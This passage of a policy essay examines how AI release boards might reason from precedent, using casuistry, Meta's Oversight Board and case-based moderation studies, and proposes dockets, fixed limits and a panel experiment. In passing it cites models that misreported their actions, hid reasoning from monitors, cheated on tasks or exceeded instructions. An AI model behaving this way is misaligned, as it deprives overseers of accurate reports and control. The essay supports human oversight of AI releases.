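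An AI company could do the same with past releases. If its new model is good at hiding its reasoning, it could cite GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released despite a similar problem, and leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld for misreporting its actions. Suppose there are ten past releases and each has a 20 percent chance of seeming to support approval. If the board picks one for comparison in advance, it will find support 20 percent of the time. If the company tries all ten and the chances are independent, it will find at least one supporting case 89 percent of the time. Vague standards make a supporting case easier to find. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls OpenAI's requirements for High models "super vague" and says they leave unclear how much assurance would be enough.

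Casuists can reply that Pascal attacked an abuse of their method that many casuists themselves rejected. Some required a person to follow the more probable opinion. Even defenders of probabilism came to accept that it did not apply where a mistake would injure someone else. A hunter who sees movement in a bush may not shoot because one good authority thinks it is probably a deer. This exception covers most hard release decisions, because the people at risk are usually strangers. The exception is a strong reply to probabilism, but a board still has to stop the company from searching for favorable cases.

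In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 lax propositions taught by the church's own casuists, and Catholic writers could no longer teach them. The Jesuit philosopher Kevin Wildes argued in 1993 that Jonsen and Toulmin had overlooked how much the old casuistry depended on its religious setting. Casuists and penitents belonged to one church, shared a view of the moral life, and recognized an authority that could settle disputes. People in a secular society lack that common ground, so they may choose different paradigms and describe the same case in different moral terms.

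Wildes's argument is stronger against a long series of decisions, where someone has to say which ones still count, than against verdicts that nearly everyone shares, such as the condemnation of the Tuskegee study. OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards have no authority over each other, so neither can rule that the other has misread a precedent. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. A third-party body could serve as the final authority without settling which moral theory is true, but companies would have to accept its rulings or governments would have to enforce them.

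### Who describes the case?

The philosopher Loretta Kopelman argued in 1994 that bias can enter whenever someone describes a case, selects it or compares it with another. A person decides which details to include in the description by relying on general views about what is relevant, and those views may be one-sided. Her argument extends the objection that the facts of a case do not determine which of its features are relevant, by adding that a particular person chooses those features, often before the board has met.

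Arras shows how much this can matter by telling one case twice. In the short version, a drug user with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis keeps leaving his hospital room, and the staff fear that he will infect others. The question seems to be whether they may lock him in. In the longer version, staff had promised him a television and a telephone, and when neither was connected, he left his room to look for them. The room was very cold and blankets were scarce. Nurses took his clothes to keep him from wandering, and guards cuffed his hands and feet to the bed. The doctor in charge, who was pregnant and had no protective mask, had never spoken to him. He refused one drug as a painful injection into the muscle but accepted it through a vein.

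He is equally infectious in both versions, but a committee that heard only the first would weigh his freedom against other people's safety, while one that heard the second might start by finding him a blanket. Arras thinks the doctors and nurses would probably have told the first version. He warns that ethicists who accept such descriptions without question end up "playing the role of Jeeves", the fictional valet, to their employers.

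An AI developer has more control over the story than those nurses had. It chooses most of the tests, writes most of the public record, and earns money if the model goes on sale. It can influence the verdict without lying, because a danger that nobody tests for never appears as a factor. Fortune reported criticism that OpenAI's 2025 framework revision had changed testing for disinformation from mandatory to "a voluntary consideration". If a developer skips such a test, the board reviewing its model has no result to weigh, and later boards have no earlier result to compare with their own.

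Even an honest record can be incomplete. A board that used OpenAI's June 2026 account of GPT-5.6 Sol as its precedent would have known that attackers might misuse the model. It would not have known how often the model would try to cheat on its own, because OpenAI didn't test that until August.

A biased description does more damage in a series of cases than in a single decision, because later boards inherit it. Beauchamp warns that a line of cases may "evolve in disastrous ways" if it begins with "a perilous analogy", and he thinks casuists have no clear method for preventing this. Arras's remedy is to collect more accounts of the case, including those of social workers who know how the hospital's poorest patients live. This is a good remedy in a hospital, where a social worker can visit the patient, but outsiders can't give a second account of an AI model without access to it, which the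 developer usually controls.

### When everyone does it

Arras also raised the problem of conventionalism. If a casuist starts from cases whose verdicts nearly everyone accepts, it is hard to see how the method could show that nearly everyone is wrong.

In 1803, for example, the English physician Thomas Percival wrote that if the truth might prove fatal to a patient, the patient's right to it "is suspended, and even annihilated". A casuist of the time would have found plenty of respected doctors who misled the dying out of kindness, and few cases on the other side. According to Arras, telling the truth prevailed only after a long struggle between rival ideals of medicine. Beauchamp likewise thinks that casuists without stable principles have too few defenses against prejudiced conventions.

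In AI, the convention might be that a company reviews its own model shortly before launch. A board that learned from past releases would have seen this many times and might never ask whether the review should come earlier. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began to move its reviews earlier. On August 18 it explained that the break-in at Hugging Face and the early test results for Astra had added urgency to its work on safeguards "across all stages of the training process". OpenAI questioned the convention only after an accident and an alarming test, and a more careful reading of old release decisions might not have prompted it to do so.

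The best reply is that comparing cases can undermine accepted verdicts. Peter Singer used the drowning child case this way. Paulo reports that the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think moral progress comes largely from such comparisons, and less from reflection on abstract rules. A casuist could challenge the AI industry with a case from outside it. Most people would object if a drug company's executives had the final say on whether its new drug was safe enough to sell. If they accept the same arrangement for a model that might help someone make a weapon, they need to find a difference that justifies it.

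This reply shows that casuists can criticize conventions, but not that they will. Paulo notes that the Norwegian mother who decided to shelter the resistance fighter saw him as a fellow countryman, and that the comparison with her son might have failed if she had seen him as an outsider. A board of AI specialists may likewise reject comparisons with drugs because they see drugs as foreign to their field. They can answer that software is different, and their colleagues at other companies will probably agree.

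### Overruling and fixed limits

Carson Strong argues that five common objections to casuistry all fail against his own version, which compares each case with two or more paradigms. A second paradigm does make it harder to rest a verdict on one convenient comparison, but it offers little protection if the company picks and describes both. Another reply is that rival methods share some of casuistry's weaknesses, which is true of bias. A utilitarian who relies on the developer's forecast of harm will be misled if the forecast is slanted, and *Biases in bioethics* describes a "theory dominance" bias, in which one theory crowds out other perspectives and good objections. Beauchamp, a critic of casuistry, concedes that virtually every moral theory can allow several "right" answers to one case. But the board still has to deal with any faults the methods share, and the reply works less well for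 drift. Someone who estimates the total risk of each model from scratch may get it wrong, but does not rely on a chain of comparisons that could drift.

Casuists can also borrow from courts the power to overrule precedents. A court that overrules a precedent, instead of distinguishing it, declares that the earlier decision was wrong. In 1954 the US Supreme Court rejected the "separate but equal" doctrine, which it had endorsed in 1896, as a justification for segregated public schools. OpenAI in effect overruled its decision to release the GPT-4o update within days of making it. A release board with this power could go back to the tenth step in a drifting series and declare that it should have stopped there. It could also discard a precedent if new tests showed that the original description of the case was incomplete.

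Letting a board overrule its precedents does little to keep it from becoming too lax, because a company that wants to release a model can ask it to overrule the strict precedents instead of the lax ones. Overruling also comes too late for a model whose weights have been openly released, since they can't be recalled. And members need some reason to think an old decision was wrong, which they may never look for if they share the industry's habits.

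A fixed limit is a better defense against drift, because no precedent can move it. The imaginary board could refuse any model whose estimated risk exceeded 1 in 1,000, however small the increase from the last model. Since the members cannot measure that risk directly, a limit on something they can test would work better. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking worked roughly like this for GPT-6 Astra, since the company paused some work without first having to show that Astra was much more dangerous than the previous model. A fixed limit also leaves less room for lax comparisons, since the company cannot avoid it by citing a more lenient decision.

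However, limiting the risk of each release does not limit the total risk. If a company makes 100 releases, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. The board would need a second limit on the combined risk of all releases. The company would also have to be unable to change either limit, since otherwise it could let the limits drift as easily as its verdicts. A limit also cannot correct a biased test. If the developer never tries hard enough to make its model break into a bank, the model's measured risk will stay below the limit even if the model is capable of the break-in.

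Fixed limits may even make conventionalism worse, because the people who write them share the habits of their time. Percival believed that a doctor could have a duty to lie to a patient, and the American Medical Association modeled its first code of ethics, written in 1847, on his work.

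## How could a review board put case reasoning into practice?

Meta's Oversight Board, which the company has funded since 2020, works much as a casuist would want. Its roughly 20 outside experts review Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, publish their reasons, and treat the board's earlier rulings as precedents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have nothing comparable for release decisions.

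### Meta's Oversight Board

Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the board, told Lawfare he sees its work as a kind of judicial review. Meta's published rules serve as the statutes, and the members ask whether the company followed them and respected international human rights law. Under the board's charter, as quoted in the legal database CYRILLA, earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially similar.

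Meta must carry out the board's ruling on an individual post but can ignore its wider recommendations, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. For example, the board ordered Meta to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and also made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

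The legal scholar Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, calls the board's use of precedent "quite casual". In June 2022, the board let Meta put a warning screen over a graphic video of a wounded person in Sudan, since users could still click through. Five months later, it rejected a warning screen over a photo of what looked like a dead body in Ukraine, listing the Sudan case among its authorities without discussing it. In June 2023, it approved a screen over a video of Armenian prisoners of war and casualties. It acknowledged the tension with the Ukraine ruling but barely explained it.

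Douek does not think the rulings necessarily conflict. The board could have explained in a sentence that the Ukraine photo was less gory than the Sudan video. Meta's moderators would then have known that visible injury was the factor that mattered. Part of the problem is that different panels decide different cases and nobody signs the opinions. By July 2023, only 14 of 39 decisions mentioned a minority view, usually in a sentence or two that did not say how many members held it.

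Douek also complains that the board has never worked out how human rights law, written for governments, should apply to a company. A casuist can partly dismiss this complaint, because members can agree about a photo without sharing a theory of free speech. But a board fails by casuistry's own standards if it cannot explain how that photo differs from a video in an earlier case.

Critics have accused the board of political inconsistency too. In the Cato Institute's *New Report Analyzing Meta's Oversight Board Finds Mixed Impact Advancing Free Expression*, a former member of Meta's policy team reports that, across more than 100 cases, the board let left-leaning speech stay online 90 percent of the time and right-leaning speech 41 percent. This may be bias, but the posts could also have differed in how threatening or hateful they were. A fair test would compare posts that differed only in their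 politics.

The board's effect on Meta is easier to count than its effect on users. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 317 recommendations since 2021 and reports that Meta had implemented, was working on, or said it was already doing 74 percent of them. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta "implemented" about 75 percent, a figure that probably includes unfinished work. Of the 89 recommendations that Meta tracked in its report on the second half of 2025, 21 were complete and 49 were in progress.

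Some of the changes are real. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) credits the board with improving the notices users get when Meta removes a post because a government says it breaks local law. Over a year, the share of users notified rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram. Douek objects that such figures show only that Meta did something, and that nobody has measured whether people are better off.

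Meta can also change the rules that the board applies. It revised its hateful conduct policy in January 2025, and the board complained that Meta had done so "hastily" and outside its regular procedure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*.

### Guiding a model's answers by cases

Computer scientists have tested precedents under more controlled conditions. Their research concerns how a model should answer a user, not whether a company should release the model, but it helps show whether people apply past cases more reliably than written rules.

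In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a library of decided cases to guide chatbots. They began with 33 legal questions, including one from the owner of a mobile game company who sold users' data and wanted a legal strategy. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed whether a chatbot should refuse such a question, answer in general terms or give specific facts. They also said what would change their minds, such as learning that children played the game. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the question, each changing one of these details, for members of the public to judge.

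Pairs of cases that differ in a single feature are useful for casuistry but rare in ordinary experience. A release board could write its own. For instance, members could vote on the same model twice, first with open weights and then behind a public interface.

In *Case Law Grounding*, first posted in 2023, Chen and Zhang (2025) compared precedents with rules in an experiment with 95 people. Members of three Reddit forums decided whether comments should stay up, and two groups of paid online workers rated posts from 1 to 5 for toxicity. Some worked from written guidelines. Others saw 15 similar past cases and marked the ones that applied, and the verdicts in those cases determined the result. The researchers checked how often each method matched the group's own recorded judgments.

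Precedents beat guidelines by 16 to 23 percentage points in four of the five groups. When a language model did the sorting instead of a person, the gain in those groups was 21 to 33 points. In both cases, the exception was a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents had less to clarify there because the moderators were lenient.

The participants who saw past cases also gave their own verdict, which could differ from the precedents they had picked. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on guidelines. In the fifth group, they were better by 20 points. If release boards are like the four groups, members who only read earlier decisions and then vote as they please will gain little from them.

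The experiment measured consistency with past decisions, so a forum that had been deciding unfairly would have scored well by continuing to do so. Release boards also have far fewer cases. Each participant saw 15 precedents for a single comment, about twice the number of well-documented release decisions. Chen and Zhang found that accuracy became unpredictable when they supplied only one or three precedents.

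*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) connects this research with Sunstein's work on incompletely theorized agreement. If people who start from different principles choose the same answer to a case, a model can learn from that agreement. In the *Case Repositories* method, experts choose which features to vary, and Caputo, who later collaborated with its researchers, points out that they may overlook one that matters to people unlike them. Caputo would let the public propose principles first and have a model generate cases from those. When Caputo wrote the essay in 2024, nobody had yet used the method to train a language model.

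### What a release board would need

Suppose the imaginary board of seven approves a model called Heron. Its published record might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Public release with a filter on questions about viruses, by five votes to two |
| For release | The company can withdraw the model; outside testers failed to get past the filter |
| Against release | Gives beginners some help with known viruses; sometimes exceeds its instructions |
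| Not tested | Whether it can hide its reasoning from monitors |
| Reason | The two favorable factors together were enough |
| Nearest cases | Follows Claude Opus 4; distinguishes GPT-6.1 Astra, because Heron exceeds its instructions less often than its predecessor did |
| Dissent | Two named members would have admitted only vetted users until someone ran the missing test |
| Expires | After one year, or when a new model does clearly better on the virus tests |

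The record belongs on a public docket with every other decision, including refusals. That would make it harder for a company to cite GPT-6 Astra and leave out GPT-6.1 Astra. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* argues similarly that publishing decisions creates precedent and lets outsiders criticize it. Details that would help someone build a weapon could go in a sealed annex that other companies' boards may read.

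A release board could save its full procedure for models with new abilities, so that case review does not slow every launch. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* similarly distinguishes full decisions, short summaries and rapid reviews of emergencies.

A standard list of factors guards against slanted descriptions because any test the developer skips leaves a visible gap in the record, as it does for Heron's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's June account of GPT-5.6 Sol gave readers no such warning that the model might cheat on its own. A board could draw up the list by running workshops like those in *Case Repositories*, asking people with different moral outlooks which facts would change their vote. It would also have to grade the factors, since "some help with viruses" covers a wide range.

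Recording the reason for a decision and the nearest cases addresses the problem with Meta's warning screens. Members must say which factors were enough to decide the case and how the model differs from the closest case that was decided the other way. Writing this down is tedious, but without it the next board has only the verdict to work from.

Signed dissents help readers tell a consensus from a compromise, which the National Commission's votes alone could not do. But dissent can be risky for employees. After OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff, they wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but employees who fear losing their jobs are unlikely to sign a dissent against the chief executive.

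Another reason to appoint outside members is that employees own stock in the company. The Oversight Board's open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (October 2026), called for overseers with diverse backgrounds who are independent of the companies they oversee, according to Sina Finance (2026). The Board itself depends on Meta for its budget, which the company has promised through 2028. Douek nevertheless thinks the Board has achieved meaningful independence, so funding promised years in advance may be good enough. A release board's members should also have fixed terms, and someone other than the company should choose them.

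Expiry dates address the problem of precedents becoming outdated as models improve. After Heron's approval expires, Heron can stay on the market, but nobody can cite the decision to justify releasing something else. The trigger based on test scores matters more than the date, because a much stronger model could arrive within three months.

A board also needs a rule for overruling its earlier decisions, or it will overrule them without admitting it. In 2023 the Oversight Board advised Meta to keep removing COVID-19 misinformation. It did not mention that in one of its first cases it had restored such a post because the harm was not "imminent" enough. A release board could require a written account of what the earlier decision got wrong. It could also require six votes out of seven to overrule a refusal but only four to overrule an approval, since the company will usually be pushing to overrule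 refusals.

Finally, a few fixed limits would keep a long series of small steps from going too far. One might forbid publishing the weights of any model that can guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus, and another might cap the combined risk of a year's releases. The company must not be able to rewrite these limits alone, as Meta did with its policy on hateful conduct.

All of this depends on how much power the board has. If the chief executive can treat the verdict on Heron as advice, the chief executive makes the decision, and the board's written record of the case doesn't bind anyone as a precedent.

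### Thresholds, safety cases and numerical limits

A company could instead rely on capability thresholds, which are faster and more predictable than precedents because the company writes them before it has a model to sell. Thresholds work well when a test gives a clear result, but less well when the test cannot rule out a danger, and they do not help with problems that nobody has written a threshold for. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how they behaved, not because either had crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

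A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs write them. For Heron, the main claim might be that the public will not get serious help with biological weapons from it. The company would support this with four smaller claims: the filter blocks dangerous questions, skilled testers cannot get around it, staff will quickly close any gap that users find, and thieves cannot steal the weights.

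This is better than precedent for a truly new model, because the argument has to fit only that model. It also shows the weak points. If each of the four claims has a 95 percent chance of being true, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 81 percent.

Someone has to decide whether the evidence for each claim in a safety case is strong enough, and the people who write the case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people involved had assumed the plane was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A board can reason from precedent to check its own leniency, by asking what evidence it demanded for the same claim last time.

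Numerical risk limits, unlike the other methods, let a board add up risks. A board with a yearly limit can see that 20 releases, each acceptable alone, may be unacceptable together. Aviation regulators set such limits for airliners, and expect each kind of catastrophic system failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support estimates like that with long records of how parts fail.

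A release board has no such record, so its estimate depends heavily on what it compares the model with. Suppose a new model is very good at finding software flaws. One member estimates the danger from the history of hacking tools, which have caused costly but limited damage. Another compares the model to a new kind of weapon and arrives at a figure 100 times as high. The board must settle which past cases the model resembles before it can estimate the risk and apply the limit. A numerical limit also will not satisfy a member who objects to imposing any grave risk on people who never agreed to it.

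### Using the methods together

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whose work Caputo discusses, thought that a general rule has a core of clear meaning and a fringe where its meaning is uncertain. Thresholds can handle the core and precedents the fringe. A board might proceed in this order:

1. It checks the fixed limits. If the model exceeds one, the board refuses it, whatever the earlier cases.
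2. It checks the thresholds. If tests clearly put the model below all of them, and it behaves no worse than its predecessor, the board approves it in a short decision.
3. If the model is above a threshold, the developer submits a safety case for its safeguards.
4. If the tests are inconclusive, or members disagree about whether the safety case is strong enough, the board compares the model with earlier ones.

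Claude Opus 4 would have reached the last step in May 2025, because Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. The board would have had no close precedent. When OpenAI faced a similar doubt about ChatGPT agent two months later, a shared docket would have included the Claude decision as a precedent. After several such decisions, a board could turn its usual answer into a rule. Chen and Zhang note that online communities already use disputed cases to write new guidelines.

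The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases and otherwise relies on judgment, guided by explanations of why Anthropic wants Claude to act in certain ways. These explanations guide choices that the rules do not cover, as precedents would for a release board. But they come from a single author, so they can rest on one view of what matters. Seven people with different moral outlooks might find it easier to agree on a decided case than on an explanation. Caputo suggests giving models both, with decided cases to show what each principle means in practice.

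### An experiment with past releases

Researchers could test much of this now by giving independent panels the same files on past releases. They wouldn't need a new model or any company's permission.

Each file would contain only what the developer knew when it made its decision. The researchers would change the names and some of the figures, since a panelist who recognized GPT-2 would know the outcome. They could add a few invented files, each differing from a real one in a single factor. They should also shuffle the files, because the order in which people read cases can affect their verdicts.

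Thirty panels of five people would be enough for a first trial. Ten panels with mixed moral outlooks would get only a set of thresholds. Another ten mixed panels would also get a docket of decided cases, which they would have to follow or distinguish. The last ten would get the docket too, but the members of each panel would share a moral outlook. Five of these panels would be made up of people who judge by consequences, and five of people who put rights first. Everyone would vote privately before the discussion, and afterward each panel would record its verdict, any conditions and its reason.

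The simplest measure is how often two panels reach the same verdict. If ten panels split six to four on a file, 21 of the 45 pairs agree, or 47 percent. If they split nine to one, 36 pairs agree, or 80 percent. A jump of that size among the panels with the docket would be good evidence that precedents help. The private votes would show whether discussion had brought different panels closer together or had only increased agreement within each panel.

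The researchers should compare conditions and reasons separately, since two panels can approve the same model on very different conditions. For reasons, they could adapt the measure that Trace and Kolstoe used on English ethics committees, and calculate the share of each panel's cited factors that at least half of the other panels also cite. If the panels reach the same verdicts for different reasons, they are behaving as Toulmin said the National Commission did.

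The single-outlook panels test the role of moral theory most directly. For each file, there are 25 ways to pair a panel that judges by consequences with one that puts rights first, and 20 ways to pair two panels of the same kind. If the mixed pairs agree about as often as the same-kind pairs, moral theory made little difference to the verdicts. This comparison would be worth making separately for files that combine a grave risk to strangers with a large benefit, where the two kinds of panel are most likely to disagree.

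The panelists would have no launch date to meet and no stock in the company, so they might agree more easily than a real board. Even high agreement would not prove them right. The file on the GPT-4o update offers a partial check, because OpenAI later said that releasing the update was a mistake. The panels would see only what OpenAI saw before the release. If nearly every panel approved the update, they would have agreed on the same mistake.
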